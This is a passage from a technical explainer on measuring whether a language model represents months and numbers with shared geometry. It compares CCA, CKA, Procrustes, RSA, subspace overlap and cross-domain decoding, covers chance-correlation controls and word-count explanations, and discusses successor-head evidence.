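are the cosines of the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one left among directions at right angles to those already used. For two subspaces of *k* dimensions, the mean squared cosine, ‖UᵀV‖²/k, is a common measure of subspace overlap. It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones.

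For the two circles, both angles are 90 degrees and the overlap is 0.

Canonical correlations are also cosines of principal angles, but CCA compares the lists of scores that each table can produce, which lie in a space with one dimension per item. Subspace overlap compares directions in the space of activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a measure called the eigenspace overlap score, which belongs with CCA despite its name and would give the two circles a score of 1.

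Subspace overlap doesn't depend on how the items are arranged within each subspace or how they are paired across domains. It also gives a direction with hardly any variance the same weight as the main one. The alignment index corrects this weighting. It takes the leading PCA directions of one domain, measures how much of the other domain's variance they capture, and divides by what the same number of the other domain's own directions would capture. Suppose the number plane shared one direction with the month plane, giving an overlap of 0.5. If the numbers lay on an ellipse three times as long as it is wide, with its long axis along the shared direction, the alignment index would be 0.9.

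Something like the two circles occurs in the human brain. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 neurons in 21 people who chased prey around a screen with a joystick. The neurons encoded the positions of the player and of each prey. The alignment index between the maps for the prey that a player went on to catch and the prey that got away was only 0.13, but a linear transformation fitted between the two maps predicted 85% of the variance in conditions left out of the fit. The transformation was fitted between four-dimensional subspaces constructed to be perpendicular, and each subspace held only about 40% of the variance in its own map, so the result doesn't describe the whole code.

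Interpreting an overlap also requires a baseline. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions have an expected overlap of about 0.0005, but activations aren't spread evenly across those dimensions. If a few directions carry much of the variance for every word, months and numbers will overlap more than random planes do, but so will unrelated sets such as months and kitchen utensils. Overlaps with other sets of words from the same layer are therefore a fairer baseline.

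### Testing a readout on the other domain

Cross-domain decoding fits a linear readout on one domain and tests it unchanged on the other. A readout of a value *t*, such as position in the list, minimizes

Σᵢ (tᵢ − b·xᵢ − c)²

over the centred months, and the test is how well b·yᵢ + c predicts the same value for the centred numbers. The method ignores everything at right angles to *b*. It counts the domains as the same if they encode the chosen value along that one direction, with the same sign.

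This test is well established in neuroscience. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, used it to define when the brain represents a variable abstractly. They studied monkeys performing a task and tested whether a decoder trained under some task conditions still worked under the others. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* illustrates the idea with a ring. A classifier learns to tell the top of the ring from the bottom using only points on the left side, and is then tested on points on the right. It does well if the ring is flat and worse if the ring bends out of its plane.

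For the two circles, a classifier can learn to separate January to June from July to December perfectly. Its direction lies in the month plane, where every number has a score of 0. It therefore puts all twelve numbers in the same half and gets six right, which is no better than guessing.

Decoding and subspace overlap usually agree, but either can be high while the other is low. If the number plane is tilted by 10 degrees towards the month plane, the principal angles are 80 degrees instead of 90, and the overlap is still only 0.03. But the numbers now have small scores with the correct signs along the month directions, so without noise the classifier gets all twelve right. This may help explain why decoders in the study by Chericoni and colleagues transferred from one map to another despite the low alignment.

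If both circles lie in the same plane but the numbers are rotated by 180 degrees, the overlap is 1, and CCA, Procrustes alignment, RSA and CKA also give perfect scores. The classifier, however, gets all twelve numbers wrong. Accuracy far below chance is a sign that the two domains share a direction but use it with opposite signs. An analyst who looks only for high accuracy would miss this shared structure.

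### Stretching one circle

If we stretch the number circle in the perpendicular-planes example by a factor of three along one axis, the number 3 moves from (0, 0, 0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0, 1.5, 0.87). The order around the loop stays the same, but 1 and 7 are now much further apart than 4 and 10.

Both canonical correlations stay at 1. The PLS covariances change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.5 and 0.5, so PLS now has a clear first component instead of a tie. Principal angles and subspace overlap don't change, because the ellipse lies in the same plane as the circle did. The decoder still gets six out of twelve.

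The methods that compare shapes all give lower scores. The singular values of XᵀY are now 18 and 6, and the Procrustes score is

(18 + 6) / √(12 × 60) ≈ 0.89.

For CKA, the same singular values give

(18² + 6²) / (√(6² + 6²) · √(54² + 6²)) ≈ 0.78.

RSA with ordinary distances falls to 0.74.

As the stretch grows without limit, the ellipse approaches a line, but the Procrustes score and CKA fall only to 0.71. A CKA of 0.75 between months and numbers could therefore mean that the numbers have almost no second dimension.

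### Whether a stretch should count

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore such a stretch. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith and colleagues argued that it should ignore rotations and changes in overall size, but not every invertible linear change. They proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change can't distinguish between any two tables whose columns span every possible list of scores. CCA's problem with twelve months and too many columns is one case of this.

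They also argued that how much activations vary along a direction is informative. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, and distances between activations, which depend mostly on those components, are useful in practice, for example for transferring the style of one picture to another. Scale also affects training, because in the linear case gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its input varies most. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score whether two networks agree only in their largest components or only in their smallest.

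Their alternative, CKA, is close to CCA with weights. Let *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ be the principal components of the two tables as lists of item scores, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be their sums of squares. The mean squared canonical correlation averages (uᵢ·vⱼ)² over the components of the smaller table, whatever their size. CKA is

Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²),

so agreement between large components counts for more.

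Kornblith and colleagues compared the methods on ten image classifiers, which they trained with the same ten-layer design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA, 9.9% for SVCCA and 1.4% for the mean canonical correlation.

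The gap was much smaller for transformers, where all the methods did reasonably well and mean squared canonical correlation did slightly better than most. However, CCA missed differences in scale between two kinds of sublayer.

Raghu and colleagues pointed out that the next linear layer can undo any invertible linear change, so such a change need not affect what the network can do. This is an argument for using a measure that ignores these changes, as CCA does. Looking for a few shared components is also a different aim from scoring whole layers. If months and numbers share a direction for early versus late that holds 2% of the variance in each, it will barely affect the CKA score, but CCA can find it, provided that the reduction to a few columns hasn't already removed it.

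Simulations support this. In *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction*, Abdelaleem, Roman and colleagues (2023) generated pairs of tables with 1,000 columns each, one shared signal, and other signals private to each table. When they kept one dimension per table, PCA lost the shared signal whenever the private one was stronger. PLS recovered it almost perfectly, but did worse once each table had 30 private signals. Regularized CCA remained nearly perfect with only 300 samples, while ordinary CCA needed more samples than columns. All the data followed a linear model, however, and 300 samples is still far more than the twelve that the months provide.

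There is also a theoretical reason to use CCA here. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues (2026) considered two goals for a pair of linear encoders: giving matching codes to paired inputs, and translating one representation into the other. Both goals lead to the directions that CCA finds.

For months and numbers, the two positions are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. The objection to CCA is decisive for a single score computed on wide tables, but much weaker for a few components that an analyst tests on held-out items and reports with their share of the variance. Regularized CCA is an intermediate method, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a family of measures that whiten the tables only partly, ranging from CCA-like invariance to Procrustes alignment.

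### Recent criticism of centered kernel alignment

CKA also has problems with small tables. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) warns that standard CKA gives inflated values when there are many more columns than items, even for random data. Adding noise to the representations, or shuffling how they were paired, raised the score.

Twelve months with 4,096 columns are an extreme case of this. Two tables of that size filled with independent random noise have a linear CKA of about 0.997, because random points in so many dimensions all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so any two sets of twelve have practically the same shape. With only two random columns per table, CKA averages below 0.2. Procrustes alignment has the same weakness as CKA. RSA on distances mostly avoids it, because the correlation removes the average distance.

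A debiased version of CKA partly corrects for this inflation. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a debiased value near zero means that the agreement is no better than chance. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) show that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased, and they propose a related distance that does have an unbiased estimator. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular corrected estimator can give arbitrarily low values for perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample both the inputs and the neurons. This is a serious problem for brain recordings but less so for a language model, where all 4,096 numbers are available.

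Although noise in both tables can make unrelated domains look alike, noise in only one can lower CKA and hide a real match. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that when one of two otherwise identical representations carries a great deal of irrelevant noise, CKA falls to roughly √(k/P) at most, where *k* is the number of signal dimensions and *P* the number of items. For a clean circle of twelve months and the same circle with heavy noise added, CKA would be about 0.43.

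CKA also depends on how many times a network stores the same information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features can all change linear CKA and RSA between networks that represent essentially the same information. In the circle example, storing one coordinate of the numbers nine times has the same effect as stretching it by a factor of three. CKA drops to 0.78, although the copies add no information.

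For language models, a high CKA can also be uninformative. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of Qwen3 8B with one another. Between layers 6 and 36, linear CKA was so close to its maximum that almost no detail was visible, while their own clustering measure and a simpler one based on PCA both showed finer structure. Across nine models, the layer with the highest linear CKA was still a neighbouring one 98% of the time, so linear CKA can rank layers even where its values are hard to interpret.

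### Which method to use

DuPre and Poline recommend choosing a method based on what one hopes to learn. The table lists the question each method answers for months and numbers, and gives its result for the two circles in perpendicular planes, before and after stretching one.

| Question | Method | Two circles | Circle and ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do paired items vary together along any directions, however small? | CCA | Correlations 1 and 1 | Correlations 1 and 1 |
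| Do they vary together along directions of large variance? | PLS | Covariances 0.5 and 0.5 | Covariances 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Do the domains have the same shape, apart from position, orientation and size? | Procrustes alignment | 1 | 0.89 |
| Are the same items close together, and the same items far apart, in both domains? | RSA | 1 | 0.74 |
| Do the largest patterns of similarity between items agree? | Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
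| Do the domains occupy the same directions? | Principal angles and subspace overlap | 90° and 90°, overlap 0 | 90° and 90°, overlap 0 |
| Does a readout fitted on months work on numbers? | Cross-domain decoding | 6 of 12 correct (chance) | 6 of 12 correct (chance) |

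## The sceptical view that a high correlation can show little

CCA can give a correlation close to 1 for two unrelated domains. A sceptic can attribute a high correlation between months and numbers to the small number of items, to the fact that both lists are ordered, or to regular patterns in the training text. These explanations need different checks, and some of the obvious checks are weak.

### Chance correlations with twelve items

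CCA finds strong correlations in pure noise, even in samples that look large. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, simulated two independent tables of random numbers with 500 samples, one with 100 columns and the other with 150. The true correlations were all zero, but the largest sample correlation should be about 0.86 according to the large-sample formula in their survey.

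For two tables with the same number of columns, the formula is

ρ² = 4a(1 − a),

where *a* is the number of columns divided by the number of independent samples. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) includes a short proof that this limit stays below 1 as long as the two tables together have fewer columns than samples. Past that point some correlations are exactly 1, which is why six components per domain guarantee a perfect match for twelve months. With three components per domain and the eleven dimensions left after centring, *a* is 3/11 and ρ is about 0.89.

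The formula describes large tables, so it is only a rough guide here. Bykhovskaya and Gorin also give the exact distribution for independent Gaussian noise. For two tables with *k* columns each and eleven dimensions, the probability density of the canonical correlations is proportional to

∏_{i<j} (ρᵢ² − ρⱼ²) · ∏ᵢ (1 − ρᵢ²)^(5−k),

with the correlations in descending order. The second factor makes large correlations unlikely, but its exponent shrinks with every added column and reaches zero at five. The first factor favours correlations that lie far apart, which pushes the largest one up. The table gives the results for twelve items.

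| Components per domain | Median largest correlation in noise | Value that noise exceeds 5% of the time | Large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | does not apply |

When each domain has three components, about 9% of unrelated pairs have a correlation above 0.89. With four components, a correlation of 0.89 is typical of noise. Reducing two wide tables of noise with PCA first doesn't change these figures, because the leading components of pure noise are also random.

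Weekdays are a harder case because they leave only six dimensions after centring. Even with two components per domain, the median largest correlation in noise is 0.76, and one unrelated pair in twenty exceeds 0.96.

Chance affects the directions as well as the correlations. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) generated artificial data with a known shared component and checked how well each method recovered it. With few samples, CCA overestimated the correlation, and the directions it found changed almost completely from one sample to the next. In real data linking brain scans to behaviour, about 1,000 people were too few for stable directions, while 20,000 were enough.

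Researchers who study brain-behaviour associations often judge a study by its number of samples per feature, where the features are the columns of both tables combined. *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* cites a minimum of 10 and stricter proposals of 42 and 50. With twelve months as the samples and three components per domain, there are 2 samples per feature. One component per domain gives only 6, so no analysis of months alone can reach the minimum.

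These guidelines are probably too strict for language models. Links between brain scans and behaviour are weak, and Helmer and colleagues found that errors shrink faster when the true correlation is high. If months and numbers lie on matching circles, the true correlation is close to 1 and the averaged activations contain little noise. But an analyst who doesn't know whether the circles match can't rely on this.

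### Why more prompts do not add items

Using twenty sentences per month seems to provide more data, since it gives 240 rows instead of twelve. For three components, the large-sample formula then puts the noise limit at 0.22, so a correlation of 0.75 would look like very strong evidence.

The calculation is wrong because the 240 rows are not independent. In the extreme case, the sentences have no effect and each month's row appears twenty times. Copying every row twenty times leaves the covariance matrices *A*, *B* and *C* unchanged, so CCA returns the same correlations as it would from the 12 distinct rows. Two unrelated domains would still give a median of 0.75, and the analyst would compare this with a limit that assumes 240 independent rows.

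Bykhovskaya and Gorin note that the standard tests tolerate only slight departures from independent samples. Real sentences add some independent noise, but averaging over them gives a more accurate position for March and leaves the number of months at twelve.

The same mistake can occur in a permutation test. If the analyst shuffles all 240 rows freely, March may be paired with 3 in one sentence and 11 in another. The shuffled data then has no consistent pairing, and its correlations come out far too low. Each shuffle has to assign all twenty rows of a month to a single number.

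Larger domains help. Xu and colleagues used 1,854 object concepts in their study of layers. Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word and found the expected waves across 365 dates. An analyst could pair these dates with the numbers 1 to 365, but neighbouring dates have such similar vectors that the dates also amount to far fewer than 365 independent samples.

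### Guarding against chance

The simplest way to reduce chance correlations is to keep fewer components. With twelve items, keeping two components instead of four lowers the median chance correlation from 0.89 to 0.54. Regularized CCA also reduces chance correlations.

However, as λ grows, regularized CCA approaches partial least squares (PLS). In simulations by Helmer and colleagues, small samples pulled the PLS directions towards the first principal component of each table, so the directions agreed well from sample to sample but were still wrong. If a regularized component looks the same under every set of prompts, the analyst should check that it isn't just the first principal component.

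Testing on held-out months is a stricter check because a chance match between eleven pairs rarely extends to the twelfth. But held-out correlations tend to be too low. Helmer and colleagues found that they underestimated the true value by about as much as correlations on the fitted data overestimated it. If the fitted correlation is 0.95 and the held-out correlation is 0.65, the true value may well lie between them. Xu and colleagues also held out data, fitting a map between a model's activations under two sets of examples and testing it on concepts left out of the fit.

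In a permutation test, the analyst reruns CCA many times with the numbers in a random order. If *N* shuffles include *b* with a correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1).

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005. Any search must be repeated within each shuffle, so an analyst who reports the best of 32 layers should also take the best of 32 layers in every shuffle. Choosing the layer on half of the sentences and testing it on the other half protects only against noise from the sentences, because both halves contain the same twelve pairs.

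The shuffles can also put the score on a more useful scale. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) took each score, subtracted the threshold that chance rarely exceeds, and divided the result by the maximum score minus that threshold. If the threshold for months and numbers were 0.91, a correlation of 0.95 would become 0.44, and any correlation below 0.91 would become 0.

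For weekdays, the test can try every pairing, since seven items allow only 7! = 5,040. If both domains are regular circles, the seven rotations and their mirror images all give perfect correlations. These 14 pairings tie for the highest correlation, so the p-value can't fall below 14/5,040, or about 0.003. This is still small enough for most purposes.

The more serious limit is that a random shuffle destroys the order of the numbers as well as the pairing, so a low p-value rules out only that the two tables are unrelated lists of points. If we already accept that both domains form cycles and want to test whether January belongs with 1, the alternatives are the rotations that keep the cyclic order. Months have only twelve rotations, including the expected pairing, so even if that pairing scores higher than the other eleven, the p-value is 1/12, or 0.083.

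Combining months with weekdays would give 12 × 7 = 84 joint rotations and a smallest possible p-value of 0.012. But the test needs a score that changes under rotation, such as cross-domain decoding accuracy. With CCA on two circles, every rotation gets the same score, so the p-value is 1. The analyst also has to know which rotation to expect, which isn't always obvious, as the model's unusual numbering of the weekdays shows.

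### Unrelated lists in the same order

The sceptic's second explanation is that two lists can have highly correlated activations simply because each changes gradually from its first item to its last. An ordinary permutation test does not rule this out.

Random walks show how strong this effect can be. Suppose we generate two walks of twelve points each in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where each point is a random step from the one before. The two walks are independent, but if we pair their points in order and keep three PCA components of each, all three canonical correlations come out above 0.99.

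The reason is that random steps in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. The squared distance between two points on a walk is therefore almost exactly proportional to the number of steps between them. This is true of every such walk, so every walk has nearly the same layout. In PCA coordinates, the score of point *i* on component *k* is proportional to

cos(πk(i − ½)/12).

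The first component changes steadily from one end of the list to the other and explains about 62% of the variance. The second separates the middle from the two ends and explains 16%. The third is a wave with one more bend and explains 7%. CCA matches these components across the two walks almost perfectly.

Activations in a language model are less random than this walk, and the correlations would fall if the walk's steps were confined to a few dozen directions. The walk is still a fair model for part of the problem, because its components resemble the open, rippled curves that researchers find for years and number lines. For these domains, a correlation near 1 may mean only that both lists have a beginning, a middle and an end.

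### Pairings and words that control for order

An obvious control is to change the pairing while keeping some of the order. The table gives the two canonical correlations for two random walks and for two circles, with two components per domain.

| Pairing | Two random walks | Two circles |
|---|---|---|
| First with first, second with second, and so on | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Reversed | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
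| Shifted by three places | 0.91 and 0.81 | 1 and 1 |
| Shifted by six places | 1 and 0.64 | 1 and 1 |
| Each odd-numbered item swapped with the next | 0.97 and 0.87 | 0.87 and 0.87 |

Reversing the order doesn't lower the correlations for either shape. Shifting the pairing has less effect on the walks than one might expect, because the second component follows one full wave across the list, so a shift of half the list only flips its sign.

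Swapping neighbours, so that January goes with 2 and February with 1, lowers the correlations for both shapes. If the real pairing gives clearly higher correlations than many such swaps, the match extends to the order of individual neighbours, beyond a split between the first and second halves of the year. But two random walks would also pass this test, so it can't distinguish a shared order from a shared mechanism.

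Reversing one list is informative when both domains are lopsided in the same way. Suppose a single component in each domain places its items on a logarithmic scale, with the first few far apart and the last few close together. The correlation is 1 in the normal order and 0.82 when one list is reversed. A clear drop like this would show that the domains share more than a smooth order, though the extra feature might be as simple as wider gaps at the start of each list.

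Other sets of words are a better control than other pairings. Twelve fruits or twelve kitchen utensils have no natural order, so the analyst can put them in an arbitrary order and run the same analysis, with the same layer, sentence templates and number of components. The result shows how high the correlation goes in real activations. The control words should also resemble the months in frequency and number of tokens.

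Unordered words control only for chance, so the analyst also needs an ordered list with no special connection to months, such as the letters A to L. If months match letters as closely as they match the numbers 1 to 12, the correlation reflects order and is no evidence that the model connects months with numbers in particular. If months match numbers clearly better than letters on held-out items, shared order can't fully explain the correlation.

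The same checks apply to comparisons of numbers across tasks. The SVCCA study of such tasks uses nine numbers, which leave only eight dimensions after centring, and the numbers are in the same order in every task.

### How word counts produce matching shapes

The sceptic's third explanation is that the matching shapes come from word counts. It relies on the proof by Karkada and colleagues that these counts alone can produce the month circle in models with one fixed vector per word.

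Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other, and let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be their overall frequencies. The normalized count is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

It is positive if the words occur together more often than their frequencies predict, and negative if less often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that embedding models such as word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, each of which has one entry per word.

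Suppose now that the count for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that Mᵢⱼ = C(i − j), with December next to January. Multiplying the matrix by a cosine wave gives

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12),  where λ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πd/12).

This follows from writing *j* as *i* − *d* and expanding the cosine. The terms containing a sine cancel, because three months forward and three months back have the same count. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the sine wave, with the same λ. Together, these two equally strong components put the months on a circle.

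There are also faster waves, with two or more cycles per year, which are weaker when the count falls smoothly as the interval grows. Karkada and colleagues found that in 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, the counts for months fit an exponential decline well, except for a month's count with itself. If the decline is slow, the waves with two cycles per year have about a quarter of the variance of the main circle.

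For a list with two ends, such as historical years, the same argument gives waves that don't close up. When the counts decline very slowly, they become the waves of the random walk. CCA would therefore find a match between two such lists even in a model with no mechanism that handles both.

This explanation is well supported for simple embeddings, and the same shapes appear in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Small irregularities in the text also affect the vectors. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the many Wikipedia articles about those periods.

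However, the proofs don't cover language models, which adjust a word's vector to its context. For example, the vector for "May" as an isolated word lies off the month circle in all of Gemma's layers, because "may" is also a verb. In the sentence "The month of the year is May", this distortion fades from layer to layer. Gemma also gives 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar vectors because it processes each digit as a separate token, which a smooth decline with distance wouldn't predict.

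### Comparisons with static word vectors

If word counts explained everything, a language model would add little to static vectors, which stay the same in every sentence. Hu, Niu and Varma tested a version of this idea, but they compared language models, not domains, so their results are only indirect evidence about months and numbers.

They took about 300 words, in three groups of 100, and placed each word in six prompts, such as "Thinking of the following concept" followed by the word. For each pair of models, they measured whether the same words were close together in both, using a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. At matching depths, most pairs scored above 0.7 through nearly all layers, with a modest drop near the end.

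They then repeated the comparison with the words randomly reassigned to positions in the six prompts, which broke the link between each word and its context. They also compared the language models with Word2Vec and GloVe, two sets of static word vectors. The language models agreed with one another more when the words were in their proper contexts than when they were scrambled, and more than they agreed with the static vectors. The gap between the proper and scrambled prompts grew in deeper layers.

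Hu and colleagues' comparison doesn't fully support their conclusion that the agreement between models can't be reduced to co-occurrence statistics. Two language models have similar architectures and learn from similar text, so we would expect them to agree more with each other than with Word2Vec even if all their structure came from text. The result does show that language models share some context-dependent structure that static vectors miss. We can learn little from it about months, whose circle already appears in static vectors.

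A similar test for domains would be easy to run. The analyst would apply the same CCA, with the same number of components, to static vectors for months and numbers, to the model's activations in ordinary sentences, and to its activations in scrambled sentences. If static vectors gave a correlation of 0.95 and the model gave 0.96, word counts would be enough to explain the model's result. The first layer's input is a useful extra comparison, because each token still has a fixed vector there.

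Word counts also explain a shared arrangement much better than they explain shared directions. Each domain can get its shape from its own counts, but those counts don't determine where the two shapes lie relative to each other. For March and 3 to lie along the same directions in a simple embedding model, the two words would have to appear near similar words in text.

Karkada and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, though they designed it for another purpose. They deleted the co-occurrence counts between months and found that ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the month circle. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months came out in the wrong order, because number words occur with all months in much the same way.

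So the counts between months and number words contain no sign that March goes with three. If a language model puts months and number words along the same directions, it must have learned the connection from something else. It could have learned it from dates, since people often write March as 3 or 03 and the experiment used only number words. It could also have learned it by learning to do arithmetic on months.

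## The view that different sequences share the same directions

Some interpretability researchers think models learn to link March with three, even though co-occurrence counts in text don't link them, and store the link in a simple form. On this view, the vector for "February" is the sum of two parts. One part stands for the second position in a sequence and also appears in the vectors for "2", "second", "Tuesday" and "B". The other stands for months and appears in the vectors for all twelve. The vector for each month would then differ from the vector for its number by the same offset.

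Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) first argued for this view in *Successor Heads*, a study of how models get from one item in a sequence to the next.

### Successor heads

An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that reads the residual stream at some token positions and writes a transformed version to the current position. If a head attends to a single token, the transformation is multiplication by a fixed matrix. Gould and colleagues looked for heads whose matrix turns each item of a sequence into its successor. They took a token's vector just after the first layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately, multiplied it by the head's matrix, and converted the result into scores for output tokens. A head passed for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scored higher than every other weekday.

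A successor head is one that gives the correct successor for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences. The sequences are the numbers 1 to 200, the number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", the weekdays, the months, the abbreviations of both, and the letters A to Z. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large had none. The head they studied most closely, in Pythia-1.4B, gave the correct successor eight times as often as the next-best head in that model. In 64 passages with numbered lists, it also contributed more than any other head to predicting the next number.

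If one attention head works on eight sequences, that suggests the sequences share a representation but doesn't prove it, because a single matrix can turn Monday into Tuesday along one set of directions and January into February along another. The same caution applies to *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), which compares the components that GPT-2 Small uses to continue numerals, number words and months.

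Different models may also continue sequences in different ways. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters on sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. In each model, Xu picked five heads by their attention pattern and replaced their outputs with an average. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points in Pythia 1B, 81 in OLMo 1B and 2 in OLMoE. Replacing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 21, 58 and 21 points on average, respectively, so the chosen heads did not clearly matter more than random ones in any of the three. Because Xu did not select heads by what their matrices do, this does not directly test successor heads.

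### Adding the position of one token to the domain of another

Write h(i, s) for the vector of item *i* in sequence *s*. The view is that

h(i, s) = p(i) + d(s),

where *p* is the position part and *d* the domain part. Gould and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1.4B by learning two matrices, one to extract each part. They required the two to add up to the identity matrix, so that together they account for the whole vector:

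π_pos + π_dom = I.

The matrices should then be able to combine the position of one token with the domain of another:

π_pos h(i, s) + π_dom h(j, t) ≈ h(i, t).

For example, take the Roman numeral "III" and the month "January". The first matrix keeps the position part of "III", which is p(3), and discards the part for Roman numerals. The second keeps the month part of "January" and discards p(1). Their sum is p(3) plus the month part, which is the vector for "March". Because the matrices add up to the identity, the same sum can be written as

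h(January) + π_pos [h(III) − h(January)].

The calculation starts at January and moves by the difference in position.

CCA allows each domain its own directions, but the decomposition requires the vectors themselves to agree:

h(March) − h(January) = h(3) − h(1).

In the earlier example with two circles in perpendicular planes, the left side is (−0.5, 0.87, 0, 0) and the right side is (0, 0, −0.5, 0.87). Both canonical correlations are 1, but these two differences are at right angles, so the decomposition fails.

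Gould and colleagues trained the matrices on pairs of tokens from the eight sequences. Training penalized the distance between the combined vector and the true one, as well as errors in the token the combined vector stood for and in the successor head's output. They trained a separate decoder to identify which token a vector stands for, and it was correct for 97.4% of 1,000 tokens left out of its training. On 500 new pairs from the eight sequences, the combined vector decoded to the right token every time.

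They then tried Roman numerals, which were not among the eight sequences. They combined the position of each numeral from I to XII with the domain of the first item in each sequence, such as "January" or "A". They report that this gave the right token for every numeral except I, V and X, which are also single letters. Combining the positions of these three with the domain of "1" gave 9, 22 and 24, which are their places in the alphabet.

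These errors partly carry over from one sequence to another. The position of V, the 22nd letter, gave "second" among the ordinals, "Tuesday" among the weekdays and "February" among the months, as if only the last digit of 22 had been kept. In informal tests, words outside any sequence also had a position. The position of "triangle" combined with the domain of "1" gave 3, and that of "week" gave 7.

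### What separate codes would predict

A sceptic could reply that each sequence has its own position code in its own directions, and that π_pos has simply learned to translate between them. This explanation seems to fail at first, because π_pos acts on "III" without any information about the target sequence. Suppose the recombination were exact. Subtracting the equation for position *k* from the one for position *i* would give

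π_pos [h(i, s) − h(k, s)] = h(i, t) − h(k, t).

The left side doesn't depend on *t*, so the right side must be the same for every target sequence. Exact recombination is therefore possible only if different sequences share the same directions.

However, decoding only requires the right token to be the closest match, and separate codes can achieve that. Take the two perpendicular circles again, and add a fifth entry that is 1 for months and a sixth that is 1 for numbers. January is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and the number 3 is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.87, 0, 1). Let π_pos add the two planes together, write the result into both, and set the last two entries to zero. The position part of 3 is then (0.5, 0.87, 0.5, 0.87, 0, 0), and the domain part of January is (0, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0). Their sum is

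(0.5, 0.87, −0.5, 0.87, 1, 0).

March, at (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0, 1, 0), is the closest of the 24 months and numbers to the result. The recombination gives the right answer even though the two position codes share no direction. The only sign of a problem is the leftover component in the number plane.

The perfect score on new pairs is therefore weak evidence for shared directions. The new pairs also came from the same eight sequences, which contain 1,041 tokens including spelling variants, fewer than the 2,048 entries in a Pythia-1.4B vector. If the token vectors are linearly independent, a matrix can map each one to any target, so π_pos could in principle have learned each token's position separately.

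The Roman numerals are a better test, because a translation learned for eight sequences should work on a ninth only if the ninth shares directions with one of them. The transfer is good evidence that Roman numerals share directions with some of the number sequences, though this was already likely because "III" often means "third" or "3" in ordinary text. It is weaker evidence that months do, because π_pos was trained on months.

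The leftover material in the example could also disturb later parts of the model, even if a decoder ignores it. Gould and colleagues report a similar problem as a caveat to their result. When they applied the successor head to the combined vectors, it gave the right next token for 90% of the new pairs but only 12.5% of the Roman-numeral combinations. The vector made from "III" and "January" decoded to "March", but the successor head turned it into the text fragment "cs" instead of "April". With "January" as the domain, only IV, VIII and IX led to the right next month.

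Some failures gave the right position in the wrong sequence. II combined with the domain of "1" gave "Third", and VI gave "VII". Gould and colleagues suggest that π_pos captures slightly more than position, and that the successor head amplifies a domain component which the decoder ignores. The failures could therefore reflect a minor flaw in a mostly shared code, but they could also come from separate codes with a learned translation between them.

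A more direct test would need no learned matrices. For each of the 66 pairs of months, an analyst could measure the cosine between the difference of the two month vectors and the difference of the corresponding number vectors. The average cosine would be 1 if the decomposition were exact and about 0 if the codes were perpendicular.

### Reading the last digit across sequences

The best evidence that months and numbers share directions comes from a linear probe that Gould and colleagues trained only on the numbers 0 to 500 in Pythia-1.4B. The probe predicts the last digit of a number from its vector. It has one direction per digit and outputs the digit with the highest score. They applied it unchanged to 102 other tokens, including number words, ordinals, Roman numerals, months and weekdays. For 94 of them, it gave the correct last digit of the token's position in its sequence.

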